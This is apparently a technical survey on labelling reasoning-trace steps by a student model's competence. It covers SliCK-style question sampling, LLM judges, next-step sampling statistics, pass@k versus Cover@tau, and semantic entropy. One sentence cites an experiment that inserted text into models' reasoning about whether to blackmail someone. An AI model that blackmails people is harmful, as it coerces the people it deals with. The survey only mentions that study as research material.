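In one experiment, they fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and free-form replies, instead of on question-answer pairs. A language model flagged the examples that contained facts, and the researchers generated short questions from those and sorted them with SliCK. Under ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points when they also penalized departures from an earlier copy of the model. Labelling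 a trace requires something close to their method of turning free text into short questions.

### Turning a step into a question

For each step in a trace, the developer has to extract the claim, rewrite it as a question, sample answers, judge them and assign a category. The running example, the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 13, shows where this is difficult.

The developer first has to find the steps that contain a claim, because plans and similar remarks give the developer nothing to ask about. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses a language model to sort the sentences of a trace into eight categories by function. Sentences that state a recalled fact or formula are the natural candidates for separate questions. Calculations can also become questions if the developer restates the numbers.

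A step may also contain more than one claim. "By Fermat's little theorem, $7^{12} \equiv 1 \pmod{13}$" combines a general theorem with its application to two numbers. For the general part, a developer could adapt two prompts from *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025). The first prompt instructs a model to list the concepts a problem requires, one sentence each, without any reasoning or calculation specific to the problem. The second instructs a model to judge whether a written solution applies each concept explicitly, implicitly or not at all. The implicit category matters because step 3 of the example uses the rule $7^{96} = (7^{12})^8$ without stating it.

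The rewriting prompt used by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, is a good model for the next stage. The question must contain every condition and definition it needs, test only the one fact or calculation, have a definite answer, and leave that answer out. Applied to the four steps, the rules give questions like these:

| Step | Separate question | What a right answer leaves open |
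|---|---|---|
| 1. Fermat's theorem | If $p$ is prime and does not divide $a$, what remainder does $a^{p-1}$ leave on division by $p$? | Whether the student would think of the theorem |
| 2. $100 = 12 \times 8 + 4$ | What are the quotient and remainder when 100 is divided by 12? | Whether it would choose to divide by 12 |
| 3. $7^{100} \equiv 7^4$ | Given $7^{12} \equiv 1 \pmod{13}$ and $100 = 12 \times 8 + 4$, which power of 7 below $7^{12}$ is $7^{100}$ congruent to? | Whether it would combine the two facts unprompted |
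| 4. $7^4 \equiv 9$ | What remainder does $7^4$ leave on division by 13? | Whether it makes the same calculation correctly in a long trace |

The question for step 3 has to restate both earlier steps, so it is no longer free of context. An inference has no content apart from its premises, so asking about it separately means supplying a cleaned-up prefix. The answer shows whether the student can draw the conclusion from exactly those premises, which is different from knowing a fact.

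A question can leak information about the step even if it omits the final answer. "What does Fermat's little theorem say about $7^{12}$?" names the theorem, and finding the theorem may have been the hard part. "What remainder does $7^{12}$ leave on division by 13?" avoids the name, but a student that has never seen the theorem can get the answer by multiplication. A student can also answer a yes-or-no question correctly without knowing the fact. If it calls every large odd number prime, it will answer "Is 2027 prime?" correctly every time, and SliCK would label the fact HighlyKnown. The remedy is to ask the same question about similar numbers, including composites such as 2021, and to credit the student only if it can distinguish the primes from the composites.

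Even open questions differ in how easy they are to guess. In EntityQuestions, SliCK labelled 53% of questions about a person's birthplace Unknown, but only 5% of questions about which country something is in. There are far fewer countries than towns, and a place's name often reveals its country.

Automatically written questions also need checking. Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, had a model write 3,600 questions from Wikipedia articles, and found by hand that 77 could not be answered without the article. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, filtered more strictly, discarding a fact if a model with web search flagged any of its questions as ambiguous. They kept about 2,200 of 5,000 candidates. A trivia dataset is still usable after such losses, but in a trace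 every discarded question leaves a step without a label.

### Judging the answers

Exact match worked for SliCK because most answers were names. A student asked for Fermat's theorem might write "1", "it is congruent to 1 modulo $p$" or "$a^p \equiv a$, so after cancelling $a$ we get 1". All three are right, but a string comparison would accept at most one. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledged that longer text would need another way to compare answers.

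The usual substitute is a language model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. In the study by Islam and colleagues, such a judge agreed with a person on 92.0% of short answers. Rule-based graders of mathematical answers also make mistakes. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared its rule-based grader with a strong model on 997 responses. The model accepted 12.7% that the rules rejected and rejected only 0.1% that the rules accepted. The rules therefore made the tested models look less competent than they were.

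A judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers can make a fact seem known when it isn't, a problem that exact match avoided. SliCK labels a fact Unknown only if all 170 answers are wrong. Suppose the judge accepts each wrong answer independently with probability 1%. The chance that it accepts at least one in 170 is $1 - 0.99^{170}$, or about 82%, so most facts the student does not know would count as known. With 16 answers the chance is still 15%. A developer using a model as judge should require more than one accepted answer, or have a person check the rare successes.

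Calderon and colleagues used a rule much less sensitive to such errors. They asked four questions about each fact, two in each direction, and took eight answers to each. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if more than half of its gradable answers to each question were right. Asking in both directions is useful for theorems as well. "What remainder does $a^{p-1}$ leave?" tests whether the student can state the result, and "Which theorem gives the remainder of $a^{p-1}$ on division by a prime $p$?" tests whether it can get from the situation to the theorem. Solving a problem usually requires the second direction. The models Calderon and colleagues tested were worse at reversed questions, although they recognised the right answer equally well in both directions on a multiple-choice test.

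For the running example, suppose the developer writes 16 differently worded direct questions about Fermat's theorem and takes one greedy answer to each. The student states the theorem correctly in 12. Since $P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0)$ is 0.75, SliCK classifies the theorem as MaybeKnown. Under a rule that requires a correct answer to every wording, the same student would count as not knowing it. The count is also uncertain, and a developer should record it along with the category.

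The amount of sampling need not rule the method out. With SliCK's full 170 answers per claim, a trace of 150 steps with one claim each would require 25,500 answers. But most would be only a few words long, and a theorem that appears in many traces needs testing only once per student.

### Facts the model knows but gets wrong while reasoning

The larger difficulty is that the student must produce the theorem in the middle of a solution. Hu and colleagues studied how often a model makes an error in its reasoning that it avoids when asked for that step separately. They gave 2,500 problems from BOBA, a mathematics dataset, to two versions of Qwen3-4B, and used a much larger Qwen3 model as the judge.

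The judge first compared the final answer with the standard solution. If the answer was wrong, the judge found the earliest false sentence that made the rest of the solution go wrong. It then decided whether that sentence contradicted something earlier, such as a condition of the problem, or was false in itself. If it was false in itself, the judge rewrote it as a self-contained question, which the researchers put to the original model. They counted a wrong answer as a gap in knowledge, and if the model answered correctly, they called the original mistake a *context-sensitive factual hallucination*.

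The version trained to follow instructions got 66.3% of its answers right. Contradictions accounted for 7.1% of all cases, gaps in knowledge for 3.8% and context-sensitive errors for 22.8%. So in nearly 70% of the faulty solutions, the model gave the right answer when asked the question on its own. With a second judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share was about 59%. Context-sensitive errors were the most common kind by a wide margin with both judges.

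The word "factual" has a broader meaning here than in SliCK, because the judge's instructions class mistakes in arithmetic and algebra as factual errors. In one published example, a model listed the divisors of 220 correctly but added them up to 304 instead of 284. Many of the "known facts" may therefore be calculations that the model usually gets right.

Suppose a model gets a certain kind of calculation right 90% of the time, whatever text surrounds it. Some of its traces will contain a slip, and asking for the calculation as a separate question will give the right answer in 90% of those cases. The procedure would then label 90% of the slips context-sensitive, although the context had no effect. In the main results, 86% of the errors that were not contradictions received that label, so random slips could in principle account for all the errors with that label. Sampling the step again from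 its original prefix would distinguish random slips from context effects, but the procedure does not include this.

The cause of the errors affects what a competence label means. If they are random slips, the success rate on separate questions is a fair estimate of the success rate in the trace, but if the context misleads the model, it is an overestimate.

A second experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that context affects accuracy. They added irrelevant conditions from the same area of mathematics to problems without changing the answers. The instruction-trained model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 78.0% to 71.2% on the harder MATH-500. However, the added text was meant to mislead, whereas a teacher's prefix normally is not.

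Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, measured how often models get known facts wrong, a figure that Hu and colleagues do not provide. They took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts and asked them again with different surrounding text. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, 4 to 24% of the answers were wrong. When the added text was only a request for factual answers and one solved example, the error rate was 4 to 12%. Some of these errors may be slips that did not show up in the first six attempts. When the prompt began with three questions that were answered falsely, the error rate rose to 11 to 24%, an increase that chance would not explain.

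Their results also show a real difference between known and unknown facts. Adding an instruction to be precise regardless of any problems in the text restored the right answer in 9 to 51% of the errors on known facts, but helped in at most 3.2% of cases for facts the model had never answered correctly.

A model can become less accurate over a long answer even when the prompt contains no false statements. Islam and colleagues asked 16 models for five facts about a topic, first in separate questions and then in one long query. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The next fact was right 57% of the time after four correct facts in a row, and 24% of the time after three wrong ones. Some of that difference must come from the topics, because a model that gets four facts right is probably accurate on that topic in general.

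### Why knowing each piece is not enough

Even if context never caused an error, a student that can state a fact when asked directly might not derive it while solving a problem, because the direct question reveals which fact matters. The student that states Fermat's theorem in answer to 12 of 16 direct questions might still begin with it in only 2% of its attempts at $7^{100}$.

Models can fail a problem even when they can solve each of its parts separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that this happened in 20 to 100% of cases where a model could solve every part, depending on the task. The failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, and was 18% for o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers. *AgentCoMa* (2025), which combines a common-sense choice with a calculation, reports an average gap of 29 points between the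 separate parts and the combination, and no advantage for reasoning models. The size of the gap appears to depend as much on the type of combination as on the type of model.

The study closest to labelling traces is *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, which divides mathematics problems into milestones and asks about each one separately. Depending on the model, 33 to 48% of the groups of related problems showed a composition gap, which fell to 24 to 37% after a review removed apparent grading errors. For 18 groups with genuine failures, the researchers gave another model, Qwen3-8B, an outline of the solution and the answer to every milestone. It solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts. In one group, it answered both milestones correctly every time but failed the whole problem in all eight attempts, even when given both answers.

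*Composition Collapse* (2026) found a similar difference between ways of training. A model trained by reinforcement learning on verified outcomes and a model trained to imitate the first model's reasoning traces were indistinguishable in factual knowledge, but scored 47 points apart when they had to combine facts about dates and times. The comparison is correlational, so imitation may not be the cause. But it shows that checking facts separately can give two models the same labels even when they differ greatly in their ability to combine those facts.

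### When a step is unknown alone but within reach in context

Conversely, a model may fail a direct question about a fact it can recall while reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models simple factual questions with reasoning on and off, taking up to 100 answers to each. Reasoning raised the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once, in some cases nearly doubling it. The questions needed no chain of inference, so reasoning must have helped the models recall facts they had not produced when asked directly.

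Part of the gain came from additional computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one dataset rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Recalling related facts contributed more. The researchers extracted a short list of facts from the model's reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. Giving the model this list with reasoning switched off recovered most of the improvement.

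A teacher's prefix could work in the same way. A student that fails a bare question about Fermat's theorem might produce the theorem after reading that 13 is prime and does not divide 7. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model could complete in their original Wikipedia passage but could not reliably give in answer to questions.

A developer therefore has to decide whether the student may reason before it answers a separate question. A test with reasoning off will miss facts that the student could reach in a trace, but reasoning may let the student work the answer out by another route, as when it multiplies out $7^{12}$ without knowing the theorem. Calderon and colleagues kept reasoning off when testing whether a model had stored a fact, and tested recall with reasoning on and off. Testing the factual steps of a trace both ways would separate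 facts that the student can recall directly from those that it can reach only by reasoning. If the student fails both ways, it probably doesn't have the fact, though the teacher's prefix may still supply a cue that the question alone lacks.

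## Sampling the student's own next step

A student that can state Fermat's theorem on request may still never use it where a solution needs it. To find out, a developer can give the student the solution up to that point and see what it writes next. The procedure has four stages:

1. Fix the prefix, keeping the teacher's earlier steps word for word.
2. Sample $K$ continuations from the student, stopping each one at the next step boundary.
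3. Judge which continuations are equivalent to the teacher's step.
4. Divide the number of matches by $K$ and compare this rate with a threshold.

The closest published procedures are methods for training models. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, split ordinary text into sentences, gave a model everything before a given sentence, and sampled eight attempts at that sentence. A second model judged whether each attempt had the same meaning as the original, and this judgment was used as the reward. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, did much the same with worked solutions, turning each solution of $N$ steps into $N-1$ exercises in writing the next step. Neither procedure was designed to measure competence, so some of the choices made in them don't suit a competence label.

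### What the student sees and how it samples

The simplest prompt is the prefix alone, placed in the student's own reply so that the student continues the solution instead of commenting on it. The student then has to produce the step directly, as in fine-tuning. Li's and Deng's groups both let the model reason privately before giving a step, and Li's group allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Results with and without such reasoning should be kept separate.

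Hints also change what the test measures. Deng and colleagues found that showing the model the title of the next step improved their results. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), which compares ways of getting explanations from a teacher, tells a frozen student what the current step is meant to do. Such hints can reveal the difficult part of a step, as can the wording of a separate question.

Even a prefix without hints is not the student's own writing. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) inserted sentences into models' reasoning about whether to blackmail someone. Sentences from another model had no visible effect on the next few lines in 26% of cases, compared with 11% for sentences the model had written itself at that point. A student may also ignore part of a teacher's prefix, though a single inserted sentence is more jarring than a continuous solution.

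Temperature controls how often less likely steps appear. At temperature $T$, the model picks token $i$ with probability proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$, where $p_i$ is its probability at temperature 1. If a student has two ways to begin its next step, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.6 lowers the second to about 9%. Many evaluations also use a top-p setting of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and discards the rest. If Fermat's theorem begins with a discarded token, the student will never write it that way, however many samples the developer takes. Sampling at temperature 1 without a cut-off, as far as the software allows, gives the student's actual distribution. Lower settings are reasonable for predicting how the student will behave in use, but the developer should record them with the label.

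### Judging whether two steps are equivalent

Deng and colleagues scored each attempt by its string similarity, $2M/T$, where $T$ is the total number of characters in the two texts and $M$ is the number in matching blocks. This score is fast to compute and gives partial credit, which helps in training. It is a poor measure for labelling, because "7^100 ≡ 7^4" and "7^100 ≡ 7^5" score 91% although only the first is true.

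Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning*, compared several alternatives. Their system speeds up a 32-billion-parameter model by having a 1.5-billion-parameter model draft the next steps. It keeps a draft if a judge finds it equivalent to the step the large model would have written. A judge that accepts wrong steps should therefore lower the accuracy of the final answers. On GSM8K's school-level word problems, they found the following:

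| How the system accepts a draft | Drafts accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone, no drafts | – | 91.8% |
| At random | 50% | 88.3% |
| A 7-billion-parameter model judges equivalence | 63% | 92.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.85 | 56% | 89.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 37% | 92.3% |
| Large model scores the draft at least 7 out of 9 | 97% | 82.1% |
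| Large model scores the draft at least 9 out of 9 | 93% | 85.9% |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The accuracies vary by one to four points between runs, so the small differences mean little. But asking whether two steps are equivalent clearly worked better than asking whether a draft looks good. The results suggest that a small model can often write a large model's next step, since the judge accepted 63% of drafts here and 47% on AIME 2024. However, both models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so they probably agreed more than an untrained student and its teacher would.

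A developer should still compare the judge's decisions with people's. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of decisions about whether a solution met a given requirement, but on only 80.7% of decisions about which step met it. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a model and people rated how closely the answers in lists of five agreed in meaning. The model's rating matched people's exactly for 66% of the lists and was within one point for 91%.

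If the judge's error rates are known, they can be used to correct the result. Suppose the judge accepts a share $\alpha$ of non-equivalent steps and rejects a share $\beta$ of equivalent ones. If the student's true rate is $c$, the expected share of accepted samples is $r = c(1-\beta) + (1-c)\alpha$, so

$$c = \frac{r - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}$$

If both error rates are 10%, an observed rate of 69% corresponds to a true rate of about 73%. The correction matters most when the true rate is near zero. A judge with $\alpha = 10\%$ would accept one or two of 16 samples from a student that never writes the step.

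### Crediting different steps and late ones

Suppose the student sees only $7^{100}$ and the divisor 13, and in 10 of 16 samples it writes "$7^2 = 49 \equiv 10$". This correctly starts the list of remainders, which eventually gives the answer. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that many prefixes have several valid continuations, and gives examples in which the student's continuation scored as more valid than the teacher's.

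A valid alternative shows that the student can make progress on the problem, but doesn't show that it has any basis for citing Fermat's theorem, which is what the trace will train it to do. The developer should therefore record three outcomes for each sample: equivalent, valid but different, and invalid. Only the first counts towards "derivable in context". Recording the second separately distinguishes a student that takes another route from one that is stuck. Telling valid steps from invalid ones requires a verifier.

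A student may also combine steps. After steps 1 and 2, it might write "$7^{100} \equiv 7^4 \equiv 9$", which covers steps 3 and 4 at once. Li and colleagues found that comparing a prediction with only the next sentence was too strict for this reason, so they gave the judge several following sentences and asked whether the prediction matched the beginning of that passage. The same rule would credit the student's combined line, but not "the answer is 9" alone, which skips step 3 and matches only the end of the passage.

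The student might also write something harmless first, such as "Now we can simplify the exponent", and reach step 3 one or two steps later. Macar and colleagues found that when they removed a sentence and resampled, its content often reappeared later, and that important planning statements were especially hard to remove this way. Because a missing step may only be delayed, the developer can let each sample run for three steps and compare the teacher's step with all of them. *MM-THEBench* (2026) provides a suitable prompt for a judge to find the model's closest step to a reference step and grade it as a match, a partial match or a mismatch.

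A late match is weaker evidence, because by then the student is working from its own text as well as the teacher's. A longer window also makes a chance match more likely. A student that guesses one of 13 remainders at random at each step has an 8% chance of matching within one step and a 21% chance within three. An evaluation should therefore report the match rates for the next step and the next three steps separately.

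The matching rule must also be strict. *Thought Anchors* looks for a sentence anywhere in the rest of a trace and counts it as present if the embedding similarity exceeds 0.8, the median in its data. This rule suits a study of how sentences influence each other, but it is too loose to decide whether a student can write a particular equation.

### What 16 samples can show

Suppose the developer draws 16 samples for each step of the running example. Step 1 appears in none of them. If the student's true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no match in $K$ independent samples is $(1-p)^K$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

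$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/K}$$

For $K = 16$, this one-sided 95% bound is 17%, so the student might write the theorem in about one in six attempts and the developer could still see no match. To bring the bound below 1%, the developer needs 299 samples without a match.

Step 3 appears in 11 of 16 samples, a rate of 69%. For a rate $\hat p$ that is not close to zero, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

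$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2K} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{K} + \frac{z^2}{4K^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{K}}$$

With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval runs from roughly 44% to 86%, so the developer cannot tell whether the student meets a threshold of 70%, or even one of 50%. If the developer draws 48 more samples and the total reaches 44 of 64, the interval narrows to 57–79%. The developer can then conclude that the student meets the 50% threshold, but still cannot tell whether it meets the 70% threshold.

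| Samples per step | Upper bound if none match | Interval if half match |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 22–78% |
| 16 | 17% | 28–72% |
| 32 | 9% | 34–66% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 38–62% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 41–59% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 44–56% |

A sensible plan is to take 16 samples for every step, then take more for the steps whose interval contains the threshold. The developer should fix the size of the second round in advance, because stopping as soon as the interval clears the threshold makes errors more likely. Some steps will remain undecided, and it is better to label them that way. Even with correct 95% intervals, a trace of 150 steps will have about seven or eight whose true rate lies outside the interval.

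These calculations account only for sampling randomness, not for errors by the judge. Also, 299 failures at a low temperature do not rule out a higher success rate at temperature 1. Even a success rate of zero does not prove that the student lacks the knowledge, since a probe can sometimes find an answer that the student never writes.

### Why one success is a poor criterion

It is tempting to count a step as within competence if the student writes it at least once in $K$ samples. For step 4, which ends in a remainder between 0 and 12, consider a student that guesses evenly among the 13 possibilities. The chance that it hits the right remainder at least once in 16 tries is

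$$1 - \left(\tfrac{12}{13}\right)^{16} \approx 72\%$$

If the rule instead requires eight matches out of 16, the guesser passes less than once in 100,000 attempts. More samples make the first rule worse, because the guesser's chance of passing approaches 100%.

Fu and colleagues saw something similar when they let the small model propose eight alternatives for each step and accepted a draft if any of them matched. On AIME 2024, the share of accepted drafts rose from 47% to 74%, while final accuracy fell from 69.2% to 64.6%. With a stronger judge, accuracy fell only from 69.0% to 67.3%. Both drops are small compared with the variation between runs, but a drop is what we would expect if more attempts give an imperfect judge more chances to be wrong.

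Researchers use the same criterion for whole problems when they report pass@k. If the model solves problem $i$ of $N$ with probability $p_i$ per attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - (1-p_i)^k\right]$$

To estimate pass@$k$ for a problem, evaluators draw $n \ge k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. The fraction is the share of size-$k$ subsets of the $n$ samples that contain no correct one. For example, one correct sample in 16 gives an estimated pass@8 of 50%.

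Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose a measure with an explicit standard of reliability. Cover@$\tau$ is the share of problems that the model solves with probability at least $\tau$:

$$G(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[p_i \ge \tau]$$

The two are closely related. The derivative of $1-(1-p)^k$ with respect to $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, and the function is zero at $p=0$. Integrating the derivative from 0 to $p_i$ therefore recovers each term of pass@k:

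$$1-(1-p_i)^k = \int_0^{p_i} k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\mathbb{1}[p_i \ge \tau]\,d\tau$$

Averaging over the problems gives

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@$\tau$ over all thresholds. For $k=1$ the weights are equal. For $k=16$, half the weight falls on thresholds below 4.2%, and for $k=256$, half falls below 0.27%. At large $k$, pass@k therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds rather than how often.

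Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary models. One has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. As $k$ grows, the first model's pass@k approaches 100% while the second's stays at 50%. But at a threshold of 0.8, the first model covers no problems and the second covers half.

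The ranking of real models can also change with the Cover threshold. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several reinforcement learning methods and tested the resulting models on integration problems. The model trained with GRPO, a common method, came first on pass@1 (59.7%) and Cover@0.2 (66.0%). On Cover@0.8 it scored 48.7%, behind the models trained with KL-Cov (56.3%) and PPO (55.7%). On five other mathematical tasks, GRPO scored higher than the related method GSPO at a threshold of 0.2 (22.7% versus 20.3%) but lower at 0.8 (12.0% versus 15.4%).

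Before training, the model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. On a harder version of the task, it clearly beat the trained models at large $k$, but its coverage fell sharply once the threshold reached just 2.5%.

"Derivable in context" sets a minimum rate, so it is the step-level counterpart of Cover@$\tau$. The threshold should also be well above the chance of a lucky match, which differs from step to step. Even one correct application of Fermat's theorem in 299 samples would suggest that the student has some access to it, because a correct application is very unlikely to happen by chance. But one correct remainder in 16 samples is about what guessing would produce.

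### The dispute over rare successes

Reinforcement learning researchers still debate whether success at large $k$ shows capability. Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models at small $k$ but solved fewer problems when both had many attempts. Many researchers concluded that such training makes a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve, and may even narrow that range. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, take this view and treat pass@k at large $k$ as a measure of the model's "reasoning capability boundary". *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) argues that if a model keeps failing over a very large number of samples, the problem is probably beyond its reasoning ability. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) still called coverage, measured by pass@k, the primary measure of reasoning capacity.

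Critics reply that many attempts also let poor reasoning reach the right answer. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at $k=32$ for this reason, and *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons. The second precaution matters more for labelling steps, because a limit of 32 attempts doesn't protect against lucky guesses when a step has only 13 possible results.

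Zhou argued in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) that rare successes are worth protecting. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition problems. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, but pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Zhou attributes the loss to "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in about 0.2 to 10% of attempts. Pass@256 fell by 39 points on these problems.

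The explanation is that GRPO learns from groups of attempts, here eight per problem, and gets no useful signal from a group in which every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups contain no success. At 5%, 66% still contain none. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's output less varied, so the rare correct route can disappear before training reinforces it.

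To test this account, Zhou took eight samples from the base model for each problem. When all eight failed, the training penalised the model for moving away from the base model instead of rewarding correct answers. Pass@1 rose further, to 29.0%, and pass@256 reached 73.0%, with similar gains in all three repetitions.

This is fairly good evidence that rare successes have practical value when someone can check the answers. It is weaker evidence that they reflect sound reasoning, because Zhou checked only final answers. A model that had stopped guessing would also lose coverage at large $k$. The improvement in pass@1 is harder to explain that way, but the penalty also changed which problems most influenced training. The size of the loss on boundary problems is also uncertain, because Zhou reports an average of 201 lost problems overall but 654 among boundary problems alone, and these figures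 cannot both describe the same set. Cover@$\tau$ is also based on final answers, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge, so a high threshold makes luck unlikely but does not show that the reasoning was valid.

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Someone choosing problems for reinforcement learning wants to know whether the model ever succeeds, because training can amplify a rare success. A competence label should record whether the student has a basis for the step at that point in the trace, and a student that writes the step 2% of the time usually does not. That student may still be much easier to teach than one whose rate is zero, so the measured rate is worth keeping alongside the label.

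### What agreement shows without a reference

All of this assumes that the teacher's step is correct. Without a trusted reference, a developer can still measure how far the student's samples agree with each other. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes the main methods. SelfCheckGPT compares several responses to the same prompt and treats disagreement as a sign of invention. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, so that "$7^4 \equiv 9$" and "the remainder of $7^4$ is 9" fall in the same cluster. If cluster $j$ holds a share $q_j$ of the samples, the entropy is

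$$H = -\sum_j q_j \log q_j$$

It is zero when all samples mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings.

A common way to form the clusters is to ask a language model whether each of two texts follows from the other. This works for factual answers but needs care in mathematics. For example, "$7^4 \equiv 9$" follows from "$7^2 \equiv 10$", and in strict logic every true statement of arithmetic follows from every other. For mathematical steps, the question to the model should be whether the two steps make the same claim.

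A student can have low entropy on a step that it always gets wrong. Suppose one student believes that 49 leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 13. It calculates $7^4 \equiv 121 \equiv 4$ in 14 of 16 samples and gives the same other wrong value in the remaining two. A second student gives the correct value, 9, in nine samples, one wrong value in four and another in three. Using natural logarithms, the first student's entropy is 0.38 and the second's is 0.98, so the first appears more certain even though it is never right.

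*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a mistake of this kind a self-consistent error. To qualify, the greedy answer must be wrong and 15 further samples must all mean the same thing. Althoubi (2026) reports that study's main result in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Semantic entropy separated ordinary errors from correct answers fairly well, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.46 for self-consistent errors.

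Althoubi's own experiment suggests that a model's wrong answers agree more often when it reasons first. Two Qwen3 models answered questions from five benchmarks with their reasoning mode on and off, so the parameters stayed the same. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 38% without reasoning to 51% with it, and it rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. The reasoning mode made fewer mistakes, which could have distorted the comparison. But the increase remained when only questions that both modes got wrong were compared, in all nine combinations that had enough of them. The experiment used final answers, so it is unknown whether single steps behave the same way. If they do, agreement is less reassuring when the student reasons privately before writing the step.

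Disagreement among the samples is more informative. If a step has only one correct result, the student's success rate in the samples cannot exceed the share of samples in the largest cluster. For example, if 16 samples give eight different remainders, two samples each, at most one in eight samples is right, whatever the correct remainder is. The level of agreement can therefore set an upper limit on competence but not a lower one. This limit does not apply to plans, since several different plans may all be good.

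Hu and colleagues combine agreement between attempts with a check of the final answer. During training, they ask the model whether each of the other attempts supports, contradicts or is unrelated to each step of a given attempt, and score the replies 1, −1 and 0. Attempts that reached the correct final answer count for more. This gives less weight to a misconception that appears in most failed attempts, though one that also appears in successful attempts will still pass.

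Clustering is still useful when the teacher's step is available. A large cluster around a different method shows how the student usually solves the problem, and a large cluster around a wrong value suggests a misconception. If 15 of 16 samples agree on a result that contradicts the teacher's, someone should check the teacher's arithmetic before labelling the step.

### The cost for a long trace

Since each sample stops at the next boundary, labelling a whole trace requires generating about $K$ times as many tokens as the trace contains. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Labelling one such trace would take about 67,000 generated tokens with 16 samples per sentence, and about 1.3 million with 299. The student also has to read the prefix at each step, but it can process the trace once and reuse the result.

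Continuing each sample to a final answer takes far more tokens, because on average half the trace remains. Sixteen samples per sentence would then take about 4.9 million tokens. He and Li (2026) used 128 such continuations for each estimate in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, and looked for a substitute that needs less compute. Private reasoning before each step uses up most of the tokens saved by sampling only that step. At the 8,192-token limit that Li and colleagues set, 16 samples per sentence could take up to 19 million tokens.

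The judge adds about 2,300 comparisons per trace. Grouping identical or trivially reworded samples beforehand reduces this number considerably, since a confident student writes nearly the same line each time. A developer can also skip remarks that need no label and focus the second round of sampling on steps near the threshold.

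## Checking steps with verifiers and completed solutions

Sampling the student's next step shows a developer how often the student writes what the teacher wrote, but not whether the teacher's step is correct. A verifier can check correctness, but measuring whether the step is within the student's competence requires a test that involves the student.

One popular way to check a step is to have a model finish the solution from there. The result depends on the model as well as the step, so it is easy to confuse the step's correctness with the model's competence.

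### Judging by a language model

The simplest automatic verifier is a strong language model that reads the problem and the solution and decides whether each step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared several judges on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. The judge has to find that step or report that there is none. Its score, called F1, combines its accuracy on solutions with an error, $e$, and on solutions without one, $g$:

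$$F_1 = \frac{2eg}{e+g}$$

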